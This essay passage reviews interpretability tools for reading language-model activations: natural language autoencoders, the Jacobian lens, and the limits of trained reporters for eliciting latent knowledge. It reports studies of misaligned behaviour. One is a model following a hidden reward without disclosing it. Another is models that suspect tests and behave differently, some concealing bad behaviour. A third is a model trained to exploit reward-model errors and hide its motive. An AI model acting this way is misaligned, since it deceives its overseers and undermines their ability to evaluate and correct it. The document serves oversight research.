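This objective does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had read pieces of text and guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. The researchers also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After the initial training, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning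 raised this to 60 to 80 per cent. The verbalizer kept the style of the summaries, and perhaps also some of Opus's guesses about how language models work.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor might still have developed a private code within normal-looking English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points, or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

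They also used five tasks in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on one classification task with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would do well on all five tasks, so the scores measure the verbalizer's progress but don't show that it finds anything a reader of the text couldn't.

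### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text. For example, given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a source on that subject that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim left the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

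People can catch these errors by looking at the text, but not errors in claims about what the model believes, which they most need to check. One way to test such a claim is to edit it and see what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a hidden instruction that it would earn a reward for even numbers, then had a user ask for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the descriptions of its activations did mention it.

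The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not specify which number to choose. This is good evidence that the verbalizer had described something the model was using. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt.

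The descriptions have also helped researchers find problems in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

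### Beliefs that nobody can label

Of the questions put to these reporters, whether a model suspects that it is being tested comes closest to one without a known answer. Anthropic tests its models in invented situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. The researchers could not look up what the model suspected, so they changed conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed with them.

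For each transcript, they examined 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Only two transcripts from real coding work (4 per cent) met this standard, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model's output never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

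These results are consistent with the verbalizer detecting real suspicion, but the percentages can't be treated as measurements of belief. In one evaluation, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned such a suspicion. Some descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement gave no sign of suspicion. The verbalizer's failure to report a suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

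In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from invented documents describing a study at Oxford and had been trained to hide its motive. Auditors with the verbalizer identified the motive without seeing the training data, which auditors with earlier tools could not reliably do.

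However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the same documents and might have recalled them itself when an activation touched on a related subject. A verbalizer for a later layer did not mention reward models, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. Still, it is hard to tell how much of a given description comes from the activation and how much from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation.

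This method is very attractive for ELK because a labeller's mistakes don't directly affect the training signal. But the objective doesn't favour the facts that overseers care about. If an activation encodes both where the diamond is and what a person would believe about it, describing either one helps with the reconstruction. The description can also omit a fact that accounts for very little of the activation with almost no increase in reconstruction error, just as MuZero's decoder omitted the ball in Breakout.

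### What a model is ready to put into words

An important fact may well account for very little of an activation, according to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study from Anthropic. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no labels and no second language model. It measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

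J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would make the model more likely, on average, to produce at some point.

The lens often shows steps that never appear in the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

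They also split the model's representation of a concept into two parts: a combination of a few of these word vectors, and the remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Yet when the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping this part for another item's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. A description could therefore reconstruct most of an activation but miss the part that determines what the model reports.

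The researchers compare these representations to a global workspace, a hypothesized system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech and reasoning while most processing is automatic. Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human version in their commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The automatic processing is the problem for a reporter. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

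| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model must have another record of the language, which it uses to continue the passage and detect the French sentence. After the exchange, someone relying on the lens would have read "French" while the model was writing fluent Spanish.

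In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. So a model can use a fact without making it available for report, and asking about the fact can make it available. But an overseer who adds a question to the prompt is reading a different computation from the one that produced the original output.

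This distinction could matter a lot in the SmartVault. A predictor might account for a hacked camera automatically, just as the language model keeps track of line length, without ever representing "hacked" in a form the lens can detect. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, so it is likely to miss anything the model has no tendency to express. It also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

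The lens doesn't compose sentences, so it leaves less room for invention than a verbalizer does. But it always ranks some word first, and people still have to interpret it. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during safety tests. When the researchers removed the corresponding vectors, some models behaved badly in ways they had previously concealed, which suggests that the words reflected a suspicion that affected behaviour.

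### Making the training answers come out true

More generally, even if a reporter reproduces every answer it was trained on, we may learn very little about the network it reads, because a flexible enough reporter can interpret almost any network in a way that makes those answers true.

Even a linear probe can match any list of yes-or-no answers exactly if it has fewer training questions than activations, say 1,000 questions and 4,096 activations, and no question's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of statements in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. For an ordinary first-order language, one can build that interpretation from whole numbers, which needn't have anything to do with what the statements were meant to describe. Training might similarly attach the word "diamond" to whatever pattern in a predictor's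 activations makes the labeller's answers correct.

Testing the reporter on new questions exposes accidental matches, such as the linear probe's, but not an interpretation that follows the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller is the beginner at noughts and crosses who overlooks diagonals, a reporter might learn to use "threat" only for the activations that occur when X threatens to complete a row or column. It would then agree with the beginner on every board, including those where X is about to win on a diagonal. Its answers would accurately describe the network's state under that meaning of "threat", but they would be as useless as a human simulator's.

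One response is to restrict the reporter. If a small linear probe fails on random labels and on an untrained network but transfers to new kinds of statement, its success can't come from an arbitrary mapping from activations to labels. The probe for Stockfish's score sometimes reported AlphaZero's own judgement, perhaps because the probe was simple. But requiring simplicity can also exclude the right answer, as it did when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. The simplest rule that fits the labels may also be the one a beginner would use.

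Another reply is to test the interpretation by intervention, because an arbitrary dictionary would almost never predict how the network's output changes after many different edits. This seems the strongest reply for facts that affect what the network does next, and it explains why the edits to Othello-GPT are more convincing than the probe scores. It helps less with facts that don't affect the output, and the Spanish passage shows that a network can contain a second record that the edit doesn't change.

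The natural language autoencoder suggests a third reply, which is to check the reporter's descriptions against the network's activations as well as against people's judgments. A description that ignored the activation would not help the reconstructor recover it. The reporter and reconstructor could still develop a private code, and the paraphrasing tests are evidence against this only for the autoencoders that the researchers tested. The persistent false claims also show that a description can be good enough for reconstruction without being accurate.

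A more ambitious proposal is to train the reporter on experts' findings about what particular parts of a network do. The experts could start with small parts and follow each representation from when it first appears in training, to learn what it refers to. The feedback would then depend on the predictor's structure, which labellers who watch only the footage never see. But the reporter would also learn the experts' mistakes, and experts can explain only fragments of today's large models.

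Some of this feedback could come from experiments instead of experts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training verbalizers to predict the results of patching. Anyone can check these predictions by running the network, even if nobody can check the fact that the activations represent. A reporter trained this way would have to learn what each representation does inside the predictor. Researchers would still need other evidence that the representation it labels "diamond" refers to the diamond and not to a picture of one.
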